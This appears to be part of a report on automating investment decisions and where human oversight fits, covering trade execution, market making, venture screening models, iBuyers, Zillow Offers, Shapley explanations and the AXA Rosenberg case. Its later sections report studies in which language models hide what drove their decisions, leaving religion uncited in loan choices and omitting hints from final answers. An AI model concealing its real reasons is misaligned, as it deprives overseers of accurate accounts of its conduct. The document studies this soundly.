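This work suits a machine because the goal is easy to measure and feedback arrives the same day. The fund can compare the average price it paid with the price when it decided to buy. Single orders are noisy, but a busy trading desk has many of them. If two algorithms differ by 0.05% in average cost, and each order takes a full day to fill in a share with 2% daily volatility, the desk would need about 4,300 independent orders through each algorithm to detect the difference with a t-statistic of 2. At 1,000 orders a day, that takes about two weeks, whereas judging a manager who makes ten bets a year could take 40 years.

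Errors are also usually small. If the algorithm splits a $500,000 purchase into 100 equal pieces and overpays by 0.1% on one of them, the fund loses $5. But a faulty program can repeat a small mistake thousands of times, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

People still set the deadline and the level of risk aversion, and they are useful when something unexpected happens. Almgren and Chriss found that a schedule fixed in advance is close to the best possible while conditions are stable, but the trader should replace it after news that changes how the price behaves. For unscheduled events, they recommend watching the market and reacting quickly, which describes a human on the loop well.

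### Where approving each order is impossible

A fund that takes all day to buy a stock could have a person approve each piece of the order, although this would add little. A market maker trades too fast for a person to approve each order.

The Apple study covers about half a billion order-book events, such as new orders, cancellations and trades, over 178 trading days. That is about 2.8 million events a day, or 120 a second if they all fell within normal trading hours. At that rate, about 30 events occur in the roughly quarter of a second a person takes to react to a simple signal, and about 600 occur in the five seconds it might take to read an order and decide whether to approve it.

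A market maker responsible for 5% of those events would need about 30 people working without a break to approve its orders in a single stock. Hiring them would not solve the problem, because each approval would still take five seconds. In that time, a $50 share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by about 1.5 cents. A market maker with a two-cent spread hopes to earn one cent on each purchase or sale. Faster traders would buy from it when its price was too low and sell to it when its price was too high, so it would lose money on many of its trades.

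For a market maker, human oversight has to apply to the program and its limits, such as the largest order it can send and the largest position it can hold. People can approve both before trading starts and change them later, but automatic checks have to enforce the limits in between.

### How much trading is electronic

Most available statistics measure electronic trading, in which the two sides agree a trade through a computer system rather than by phone. These statistics don't show whether a person or a computer decided to make the trade. A trade counts as electronic even if a manager picked the bond after a month of research and clicked "buy".

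The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), found that about 75–80% of share trading volume between 2022 and 2025 went through an order book. People can send orders there too, so the proportion traded by algorithms could be different. An older study by the regulator comes closer to measuring automated decisions. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's summary of that study, reports that high-frequency traders accounted for 24–43% of the value traded in 100 European shares in May 2013, depending on the counting method.

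*The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that 59% of currency trading was electronic in April 2025. This share was almost unchanged from three years earlier, even though currencies are among the most liquid assets in the world. BIS explains that people still use the phone for large trades, to limit market impact, and for contracts with unusual terms. *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a similar electronic share for US government bonds, at 61% in October 2026.

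Corporate bonds are further behind. The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026) puts the electronic share at 53% for US investment-grade bonds, which come from companies with good credit ratings, and 34% for high-yield bonds, which come from riskier companies. The 53% may reflect one good month rather than a trend, because Coalition Greenwich, which gathers these data, described the investment-grade share as steady near 50% only weeks earlier in *Why dealers are net short corporate bonds* (2026). The share has still grown greatly since 2013, when it was 8% according to Coalition Greenwich's *In the news* page.

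Bonds lag partly because there are so many of them. A company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026) reports that 46,156 different bonds traded in the EU and UK in the first half of 2025. In the United States, Coalition Greenwich counted just over 11,000 different bonds traded on an average day in April 2026. Combined with The DESK's figures for volume and trade size, that count implies about a dozen trades a day for each bond that traded.

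An order book would be nearly empty at that pace, so investors ask several dealers for a price. But each dealer learns that a large trade is coming and may adjust its prices. For a big sale, calling one trusted dealer can be cheaper.

Even large corporate bond trades are changing. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) cites a Barclays analysis of investment-grade trades worth $5 million or more. About 35% now go through electronic requests for prices or portfolio trades, in which a dealer quotes one price for a whole bundle of bonds, up from 7% just under a decade ago.

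For Dawson's conditions, the modest share of corporate bonds traded electronically suggests that well-documented terms are not enough without liquidity. But a bond that seldom trades also has few recorded prices to learn from, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of liquidity from that of data.

### AI agents in thin crypto markets

A trading rule taken from a busy market can do poorly in a thin one. In *Automated Trading Systems*, Hudak applied a standard rule from developed markets to an index of Slovak shares in the mid-1990s and found that buying and holding the index was 7.8 times as profitable. A modified rule appeared to earn almost 90% a year, but Hudak had chosen it as the best of 100 versions on the same data and assumed no commissions.

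*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined crypto projects that claim to use AI to invest on public blockchains. The researchers began with more than 1,900 AI-labelled projects and chose ten investment projects to study closely. Only three of the ten traded with pooled money, and even for those, they couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade.

They then measured the results of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. Each project had a treasury, the pot of money it invests, and its own token, which the public could buy. Token holders did not necessarily have a claim on the treasury. The researchers used daily balances and prices to estimate the profits of the treasuries and of 925,323 digital wallets that had held the tokens.

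At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million, while the token holders had lost $191.7 million. At the peak, the holders had been ahead on paper by either $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion (the paper gives both figures). About 62% of wallets lost money, and the top 1% of winning wallets took 81.4% of all gains. The median loss was between zero and about $30 in every project, but some wallets lost tens of millions.

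The tokens fell by 93% on average from their highest prices. Solana's own currency fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period, so a general decline in crypto explains only part of the drop. Many tokens had also been worth far more than the money behind them. The token of Axelrod, a project outside the group of 11, reached a total value of $22.7 million, although the project's treasury never held more than $2,244.

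Thin markets affected the treasuries too. Every project in the wider analysis had at least one token worth less than $10 million in total among its largest holdings, and Yu and colleagues point out that agents in such markets move prices with their own trades. This also makes the treasuries' profits uncertain, because part of the $34.3 million is the market value of unsold tokens, and selling them would push the price down.

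Blockchains add another cost because other traders can often see a pending order before it is final and pay to have their own go first. Zhu and Cai note that this cost and fees can wipe out the entire profit from a correct forecast.

The study is weak evidence about AI's trading skill, because many of the projects may have used little AI. It also covers only one boom and bust, and its daily data count gifts and transfers of tokens as purchases. Still, the study shows that a program can get permission to trade and attract hundreds of thousands of backers in a market where nobody could invest large sums well.

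### Undoing a mistake

Liquidity also determines how much it costs to reverse a decision. Suppose a program buys $1 million of the wrong asset, and the price returns to its earlier level before the fund sells. Buying and selling would cost about $2,700 in the liquid share and $67,000 in the token, by the square-root rule. Someone who bought the wrong building might need months to find a buyer, and a stake in a young company may have no buyer at any reasonable price.

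Human approval before a purchase is most valuable when reversing the purchase would be expensive, which is a strong reason to put a person in the loop for illiquid assets. For a liquid share, a person on the loop can often correct a mistake afterwards if they notice it before it grows. Besides stopping the program, they have to deal with whatever it bought, because the fund still owns it.

Liquidity can disappear when investors need it most. Market makers may widen their spreads or withdraw when prices move sharply, as many did in the Flash Crash of 2010. This can happen even when trading volume is high, because volume counts completed trades, and the order book may still be almost empty.

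People do not always leave electronic markets when volatility rises. The electronic share of currency trading held steady in April 2025, when US tariff announcements caused sharp price moves, and the share for US government bonds reached a two-year high in October 2026, during another volatile period. But these are monthly averages, which could miss a few minutes of severe disruption.

A fund can allow for this by basing its limits on a bad day. Suppose it wants to be able to sell its whole position in the share in one day without moving the price by more than 0.5%. In normal conditions, it could hold $6.25 million. If volatility tripled to 6% and daily volume halved to $50 million, it could hold only about $350,000.

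## Markets where buyers must be let in

On an exchange, sellers don't choose who buys their shares. Anyone with a broker and enough money can pay the posted price, and an order from a program is worth as much as one from a person. In a private deal, the owner picks the buyer and may turn down the highest offer because another buyer seems more useful or more trustworthy.

Access to exchanges isn't perfectly equal. Some firms pay to keep their computers next to the exchange's, which lets them react sooner, and the most detailed price feeds cost more than most individuals can afford. A fund that wants to profit from a falling price usually has to borrow shares and sell them, but brokers may have none to lend or charge a high fee. These limits can ruin a strategy that depends on speed or short selling. Investors can overcome most of them with money, but money is often not enough to get into private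 markets.

### From hearing of a start-up to owning part of it

Suppose a young software company is raising $5 million. Before a venture capital fund can buy a stake, it has to find out that the company exists and wants money. *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024) notes that newer data tools can find any start-up with a digital presence, not only those investors hear about through their professional networks. A program can search company registers, websites and job adverts every night, but it will miss a founder who has so far told only a few friends.

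The fund then decides which companies deserve attention. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) cites a survey in which the average US firm considered 200 companies and invested in four. A model can rank 200 companies in minutes. Next, the partners meet the founders, call their former colleagues and check the accounts. Software can help by comparing what the founders said with the documents, but a former employer will probably be more candid with someone they know.

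Finally, the fund has to win a place in the round. Investors may offer the founders of a promising company $20 million when they need only $5 million. The founders will compare prices, but they may also care about who would join the board, who can introduce customers and whose name would impress later investors. A program can calculate a price and draft the offer, but it can't give the fund a reputation.

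Being refused is expensive in venture capital because a few big successes earn most of the money. In a made-up example, a model picks 20 start-ups, of which four will return 15 times the money invested and 16 will return half. A fund that puts $1 million into each turns $20 million into $68 million, a return of about 13% a year over ten years.

Now suppose three of the four best companies prefer a better-known investor, and the others accept the fund's offer. The fund turns $17 million into $23 million, or about 3% a year. It could try to win over the three by paying double the price, but each $1 million would then buy half as large a stake, and the fund's return would be about 9% a year. The model's ranking is equally good in all three cases, and a backtest that lets the fund buy into any company would show 13%.

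### Tests of models against venture investors

Lyonnet and Stern used French survey and tax records on 121,936 new companies, including many that never had a venture investor. They trained a model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict revenue from facts known at the start, such as the industry and the founder's education. They then tested it on companies founded in 2010.

The investors often chose well. Their median company ranked at the 83rd percentile for its predicted chance of a successful exit, which usually means a sale or a stock market listing. But they also backed companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of the portfolio that the model ranked lowest would have raised the money returned per euro invested by 40%. Investing only in the 1% of all companies that the model ranked highest would have nearly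 tripled it.

The second estimate is much less reliable because the tax records don't show which companies wanted a venture investor, and Lyonnet and Stern had to impute returns for companies that never had one. When they limited the choice to companies in the same industries and places as those with venture backing, choosing the best predicted performers raised returns by 50%. Some of the larger gain therefore seems to come from companies outside those industries and places, which might have refused the money. The 40% estimate avoids this problem because the founders had already accepted these investors.

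Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, also avoided the problem of access by comparing start-ups with an index fund, which anyone can buy without a founder's agreement. Davenport's data covered more than 16,000 start-ups and over $9 billion of investment. Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* explains that the start-ups had all attended one of the top 100 accelerators, which are training programmes for young companies, between 2009 and 2016. According to LeCompte, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained a model on the years to 2013, tested it on the rest, and used the S&P 500 share index as the alternative investment.

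The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), describes about half of the investments as predictably bad, meaning that their predicted return was below that of the alternative. They cost the investors a cumulative total of more than $900 million, or about 10% of the money in the sample. The result may be overstated because commercial databases such as PitchBook, which Davenport used, keep updating their company records. If some of the data postdate the investments, look-ahead bias would make the bad ones appear more predictable than they were.

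Both studies suggest that models could be useful for rejecting deals, since a fund needs nobody's consent to say no. But a fund that rejects too much can miss the few companies whose returns cover the losses on the others. *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) found that venture firms that adopted data technologies got better at screening start-ups similar to those in past data. These firms also shifted their money towards such start-ups and became less likely to finance innovative ones that achieved rare, major success.

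### Language models as judges of founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on anonymous profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of US companies. The models predicted whether each founder's latest company would succeed, based on the founder's education, jobs and earlier ventures. Success meant selling or listing the company at a value above $500 million, or raising more than $500 million. By design, 9% of the founders had succeeded, compared with 1.9% of start-ups in the real market.

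| Model | Share of its picks that succeeded | Share of all successes it picked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o had the best overall score on a measure that gives more weight to avoiding bad picks than to finding every success. The founders it picked succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the test. In the real market, the picks of leading venture firms succeeded 5.6% of the time, 2.9 times the average, and those of the accelerator Y Combinator succeeded 3.2% of the time.

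Chen and colleagues warn that these multiples may not hold at the real success rate. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders and, by implication, about 3.9% of the others. If it did the same in a market where only 1.9% succeed, a rough estimate is that 7.4% of its picks would be successes, which is still better than the leading firms' 5.6%.

Real start-ups are probably harder to judge than those in the test, though. A company that sold for $100 million counts as neither a success nor a failure under the test's definitions, so the models mostly had to separate huge successes from clear failures. The comparison with people is also inexact. The leading firms could invest only where founders accepted them, while the models could pick anyone. But those firms also see many of the best deals and help their companies after investing, so their 5.6% doesn't measure picking skill alone.

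Some models may have recognised the founders, much as GPT-4o recognised companies from anonymous earnings calls. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to name successful founders from the final profiles, it identified 1.3% of them. Recognition at that rate would hardly affect GPT-4o's score, but it could matter for DeepSeek-V3, which picked only 42 founders, 24 of them correctly. When the profiles were less thoroughly disguised, the success rate of GPT-4o's picks rose from 29.1% to 45.8%, and Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains most of the increase. Newer models may reason better about founders, but their training data probably also includes more about what became of them.

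### Start-ups that never got the money

Investors know much more about the companies they funded than about those they rejected, and this can bias a model trained on their data. Suppose investors fund every graduate of one famous university who applies, but only the most impressive founders from elsewhere. Among the funded companies, those with founders from elsewhere will do better. A model trained on these companies may score a less famous university as an advantage, and then recommend applicants whom the investors were right to reject.

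Funding also changes the outcome, since a start-up with $5 million and an experienced board member may succeed where it would have failed without them. VCBench counts raising more than $500 million as a success, so a model can score well partly by predicting which founders investors will like.

The French tax records help because they follow companies that no venture investor funded, but they can't show how those companies would have done with funding. A lender can learn how rejected applicants would have done by randomly approving a few small loans that it would normally refuse. A venture fund that tried this would have to risk perhaps $1 million on each company and wait up to ten years for the result.

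### When relationships mislead investors

Investors often argue that personal contact gives them information that no database has. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport says they insist "you have to be in the room" to see a founder's passion. Davenport attributes this to overconfidence, and found suggestive evidence that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds.

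Lyonnet and Stern measured a similar pattern. Men were 1.4 times as likely to get venture funding as their predicted chances of an exit would justify, founders based in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. These founders succeeded more often on average, but investors seem to have exaggerated the difference.

The study doesn't measure relationships directly, but people who went to the same schools and live in the same city are more likely to know each other. A fund that finds deals through friends will therefore probably see too many of these founders before it has judged any company. Crumling's point about data tools matters here because a program that searches the whole country can at least add other founders to the list.

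A model can also learn the investors' habits. Lyonnet and Stern trained a second model to predict which companies got venture funding. Given one funded and one unfunded company, it ranked the funded one higher 77% of the time. Using only the founder's gender, age and education, it did so 60% of the time. A firm that trained its screening tool on its own past decisions would automate these preferences, so it should train the tool on how companies performed instead.

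The investors' private information may still be useful. Lyonnet and Stern cite a study of one early-stage US firm that was good at spotting strong start-ups but gave too much weight to the founding team. The skill and the error are hard to separate, because the same meeting can reveal that a founder understands the customers and that the founder went to the right school. A fund could have a model rank the companies before anyone meets the founders, then ask partners who want a different order to write down what they learned in the meetings that justifies it. People would still have to persuade the founders to take the money.

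### Buying a whole company

A private equity fund usually buys control of a company, often against other bidders. The seller's bank may invite a dozen bidders, show them some documents and let only a few see the rest. Software can read thousands of contracts in a day and find, for example, every customer who is allowed to leave if the company changes hands. But it can read only what the seller provides, and the seller has known the business for years.

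The negotiations that Ross Dawson sees as an obstacle to automation cover more than the price. The two sides may also argue over who pays an old tax bill and whether the managers stay, while banks decide how much to lend. A model can estimate what each concession is worth, but someone has to judge whether the other side is bluffing and have the authority to commit the fund.

Control also makes the return harder to forecast. An investor with 10,000 listed shares waits to see what the company does, while the owner of the whole company can replace the chief executive or close a factory, which affects employees who had no part in the deal. Past data can show how similar companies performed under other owners, but this company's return depends partly on a plan the buyer has yet to carry out.

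### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

Even when sellers will deal with anyone, a buyer can face adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous. This is a serious risk for automated home buyers, or iBuyers, which value a house with an algorithm, make a cash offer within hours and later resell the house.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that these companies paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes. Many owners accept the lower price so they can move without waiting months for a buyer.

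Suppose an algorithm values a group of houses at $300,000 each and is right on average. Half are worth $306,000 and half $294,000, because of things the algorithm can't see, such as a good view or a damp basement. The owners know which kind they have, and all will accept up to 3.6% less than the true value for a quick sale. An offer of $295,000 is just enough for the owners of the better houses, so everyone accepts. The company makes $5,000 a house on average, before its costs.

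If the hidden differences are larger, with half the houses worth $315,000 and half $285,000, the same offer fails. Owners of the better houses want almost $304,000 and refuse. The others accept, and the company loses $10,000 on every house it buys, even though its algorithm is still right on average. Raising the offer to $304,000 would attract everyone, but the company would lose an average of about $4,000 a house. It could make money by offering $275,000, but then it would buy only the worse houses and lose half its customers.

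The real threshold seems to be similar. Tomasz Piskorski, one of Buchak's co-authors, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to make an automated buyer's market share collapse.

Market makers on an exchange face the same problem when faster traders spot an outdated price. But a market maker can change its price in a fraction of a second and often sell the shares soon afterwards, whereas a home buyer has to honour the contract and may own the house for months.

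### How Zillow Offers failed

Zillow, which runs American property websites, started buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to homeowners, renovated the houses it bought and put them back on the market. People were always involved in the pricing. Investors who sued Zillow described offers that combined an algorithm's estimate with input from specialist pricing analysts, according to the summary of their complaint in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's ruling in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024).

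Zillow had to forecast what each house would sell for three to six months later. On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. Its result per home swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

According to the investors' complaint, Zillow was trailing its competitors by early 2021 and responded with a plan called Project Ketchup. Managers added as much as 7% to the prices the algorithm suggested, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also did less renovation work and paid less for it. Many contractors took on less work or refused new jobs, and unfinished houses piled up.

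Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It stopped buying homes in October, blaming the backlog, and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying service, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to take over. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter and $881 million in all of 2021, Zillow Group later reported.

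Zillow said house prices had proved far less predictable than it had assumed. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told analysts that the errors had gone in both directions and made the company look like "a leveraged housing trader". The investors put more of the blame on the managers' additions to the offers. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Within weeks the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the suit (Law360, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*), so no trial will resolve the dispute.

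Both explanations could be right. If managers added 7% to an offer that would otherwise have broken even, the addition alone would cause a loss about as large as the one Zillow expected. Higher offers would also have persuaded more sellers whose houses the algorithm already overvalued. But the additions can't explain why Zillow made far more than it planned in the second quarter, when prices were rising quickly.

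People helped to set prices at Zillow Offers, and if the complaint is accurate, they made the offers worse to meet a growth target, so it is a poor example of a machine that failed because nobody supervised it. They also had less time to respond than it seemed, because a house takes months to renovate and sell. Zillow had bought thousands more houses before it learned how the earlier ones had turned out, and when it stopped making offers, it still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to.

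### Where automated home buying works

Buchak and colleagues studied home sales in five American markets between 2013 and 2018, before Zillow's losses. In Phoenix, automated buyers' share of sales rose from less than 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018. They resold about half of their homes within three months, for an average of roughly 5% more than they had paid, before costs.

They were selective buyers. Basic facts such as size, age, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of their homes, compared with 68% for other sales. They bought nothing in the hardest-to-value quarter of the market, and nothing with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. The difficult homes they did buy earned the lowest returns. A home that sits empty longer is also more likely to develop an expensive fault that nobody notices, such as a leaking roof.

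A very fast market is also dangerous for an automated buyer. Buchak and colleagues used their mathematical model of home buying to simulate a market in which ordinary sales take about 30 days instead of the usual 90. In the simulation, owners of good homes had little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale. About 80% of the homes that looked good to the automated buyer were actually low quality, and its market share fell almost to zero.

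Conditions in 2021 were similar. That June, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that automated buyers should have bought less, and Zillow's competitors appear to have cut their purchases late in the year. This fits the theory well, although the researchers added their discussion of Zillow's exit after it happened.

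Careful human inspection of every house would not solve the problem if it made purchases too slow. In the simulation, a buyer that had perfect information but took as long as an ordinary sale got almost no business, because sellers were paying for speed. Automated buyers typically complete a purchase in about 15 days, which leaves time for someone to visit the house and look for damp, but not for weeks of deliberation. The researchers estimate that even with perfect technology, such companies would handle only about 20% of sales.

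Ross Dawson's low rating for automation in real estate is therefore too broad. Automated buying, with a person checking the offers, can suit a newer house on an estate of similar ones in a city where homes sell steadily. It probably doesn't suit an old house with an unusual layout, however many other sales the algorithm was trained on.

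## Whether anyone can explain the decision

Recent sales of similar houses nearby can usually explain why an algorithm offers $295,000 for a house. There is no such simple explanation when a model buys 10,000 shares because of a combination of 30 price and volume figures. Whether the model should still be allowed to trade by itself depends on why people need an explanation.

Explanations help researchers find errors. If a researcher learns that a model treats heavy debt as a good sign, the data or the code may be wrong. Explanations can also help a fund notice that a strategy has stopped working. A fund that knows its model profits from other investors' slow reactions to company results can check whether prices now react faster, instead of waiting years to see the change in its own returns. Firms also need explanations to justify decisions to clients and regulators. The law sometimes requires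 firms to give reasons, and investors may sue over how a manager described its system, as in the Tyndaris dispute over an AI-run fund. A false explanation can serve this last purpose quite well, because clients can rarely check it.

### Rules that people can read

Some strategies need no separate explanation. A fund might buy shares in any company whose yearly profit is at least 8% of its market value and whose debts are less than half its assets, then sell them after a year. Anyone with the company's accounts and share price can check whether a purchase followed the rule. A linear model is nearly as clear. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an analyst can see how much each input contributed to the forecast.

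Readable models may forecast less well. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that predicted the next month's returns of US shares from 30 measures of price, momentum, risk and trading volume. In the test period, from 2012 to 2023, the two linear models had forecast correlations of 0.017 and 0.021, while the two that combined many decision trees reached about 0.036. By Grinold's relation, the tree models would have had nearly twice the skill ratio of the linear models, before costs.

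Machine-learning models aren't always more accurate than readable ones. Once Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa had removed look-ahead bias, linear models forecast analysts' errors as accurately as machine-learning models did. A fund should therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model before ruling one out.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

When a model is too complex to read, a firm can estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to a forecast. A widely used method relies on Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method starts from the model's average forecast, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the forecast changes at each step. An input's measured contribution can depend on when it is added, so the method averages over all possible orders.

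Suppose a model uses two inputs, a share's return over the past year and its price relative to the company's profits. The average forecast for all shares is 0.5%, and the forecast for the manufacturer is 2.0%. The manufacturer's forecast would be 1.1% from the past return alone and 0.8% from the price relative to profits alone.

| Order of adding the inputs | Credit to past return | Credit to cheapness |
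| --- | --- | --- |
| Past return first | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Cheapness first | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

The two Shapley values add up to 1.5 percentage points, the difference between this forecast and the average one.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations of known and unknown inputs. Tree models allow a fast shortcut that language models don't. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 runs of a language model to explain one loan forecast with 21 inputs, even with only four random orderings of the inputs. If each explanation takes that many runs, a firm might explain a sample of its decisions but probably not all of them.

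### Inputs that move together

To calculate the model's output "with only the past return known", the software must still supply a value for the missing input. It can take that value from randomly chosen shares or from shares with a similar past return. The two methods give the same answer if the inputs are unrelated, but they can give very different answers if the inputs are correlated.

Suppose a model receives two scores for how cheap a share is, one based on profits and one on cash flow, and the two have always been equal. The model adds 0.1 percentage points to its forecast for each point the profit score is above average, and does not use the cash-flow score. A share ten points above average on both scores therefore has a forecast one percentage point above average. The first method attributes all of that difference to the profit score, because changing the cash-flow score never changes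 the forecast. The second attributes half to each score, because either score is enough to work out the forecast.

Both answers are legitimate, since the first describes the formula and the second describes the information in the inputs. But suppose a company now reports high profits while its customers haven't paid, so the two scores differ for the first time. Someone relying on the half-and-half answer would expect the weak cash flow to lower the forecast, but it would have no effect. Retraining could also make the model switch to the cash-flow score, which would fit the past data equally well.

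Shapley values can still help to find errors. If an input that should hardly matter gets most of the credit for a forecast, it may contain information from the future. Kim and colleagues also describe earlier methods that compare a model's Shapley values in past and current data to detect changes in how it uses its inputs. A model that scores thousands of shares a month provides plenty of data for this, so a change could be visible long before there is any sign of it in the fund's returns. Such a change would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the model had failed. Shapley values explain the forecast, not the market, so they will look just as neat when the model has learned a worthless pattern.

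### Written reasons from language models

Language models can turn these numbers into prose for people who find them hard to read. When Kim and colleagues gave the raw monthly figures to Qwen3-32B, an open model, only 70% of its factual claims matched the evidence. When ordinary code first calculated the changes and trends, 90% matched. When the code also worked out which inputs had overtaken others in importance, 99.6% matched. A firm can therefore avoid most of these mistakes by doing the calculations in ordinary code and using the language model only to write the explanation.

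The same study suggests that readers may trust a more detailed account even when it contains little more information. In one version, the researchers added comparisons with past periods in which the importance of the inputs had changed in a similar way. Predictions of the next month's average share return based on these periods had a typical error of 4.00 percentage points, against 4.04 for periods picked at random. Yet ten non-experts rated the accounts with the comparisons higher, at 3.62 out of 5 against 3.16, though with so few raters the difference could be luck.

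A language model that makes the decision itself and then explains it is harder to check, because the explanation may not describe what determined the answer. AlMarri and colleagues, some of them at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state investment fund, tested this with four small open models. The models estimated how likely companies were to go bankrupt, borrowers to repay loans and finance workers to lose their licences. They were also asked whether each input would push the estimate up, down or neither way, and the researchers compared the replies with Shapley values. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched the Shapley values for 57% of inputs on average when it also had to give a reason. The other three models scored between 29% and 47%, and guessing would score 33%.

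The models may have relied on the names of the inputs, such as "cash" or "profit". The test was also a little unfair, because the models were asked how an input would affect the task, not how it affected their own estimates. The models were small, and their forecasts were not much better than chance.

Larger models can also leave out of their explanations what influenced them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven language models on pairs of applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with identical finances. In the pairs where its decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other. A fund could run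 a similar test on a share report by changing only the company's name.

The text a firm keeps also affects what a supervisor can learn. *Lie to Me* (2026) put hints in questions and checked whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, acknowledged the hints. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its final answers. Two other models did so in about 98% of their reasoning but in only 3% and 5% of their answers. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 70% or 83%, depending on the automatic grader, so small differences between such studies mean little.

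Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of reading its text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which small classifiers used this activity to predict whether a model would use a hint, before it had written any reasoning. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole reasoning afterwards. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a firm that rents a model from a supplier will often lack.

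*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and found that reading a model's explanation helped an observer predict how that model would answer related questions. It helped more than reading explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so the explanations contained some real information about the model that wrote them.

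*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming a change that would reverse their own decision. But one type of prompt made the explanations more like human ones and less accurate. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models often suggested changes so large that they were bound to reverse the decision, which reveals little about how small a change would be enough. A firm can at least check an explanation of this kind by making the suggested change and running the model again.

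Asking for reasons can also alter the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most conversational models made more rational choices between risky options when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often made the choices less rational than asking for one sentence. A fund that wants written reasons should therefore test the system with that request included. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that language models can respond differently each time, so a single explanation is weak evidence.

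A model's written reasons are more dependable as a list of claims to check than as an explanation of its decision. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found reasoning errors that recurred across models, prompts and test periods, and warned about outdated information, misread ratios and faulty calculations. An analyst can catch many of these by checking the claims against the company's accounts, whether or not the stated reasons led to the decision.

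### The error that AXA Rosenberg concealed

AXA Rosenberg managed shares for institutions with a model that made decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model scored companies, another estimated risks, and an optimiser balanced the two to build each client's portfolio. In its *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, described what went wrong. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

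In April 2007, the firm introduced a new risk component, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, would be read as 0.05%, a hundred times too small. As a result, the optimiser largely ignored risks that many shares have in common, such as those that come from being in the same industry.

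An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing a newer version of the risk component with the existing one. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about it and to fix it only when the newer version was ready, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). The firm corrected its US portfolios in September. In October, Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm finished correcting its other portfolios by early November, but told clients about the error only in April 2010, after the SEC had begun an examination.

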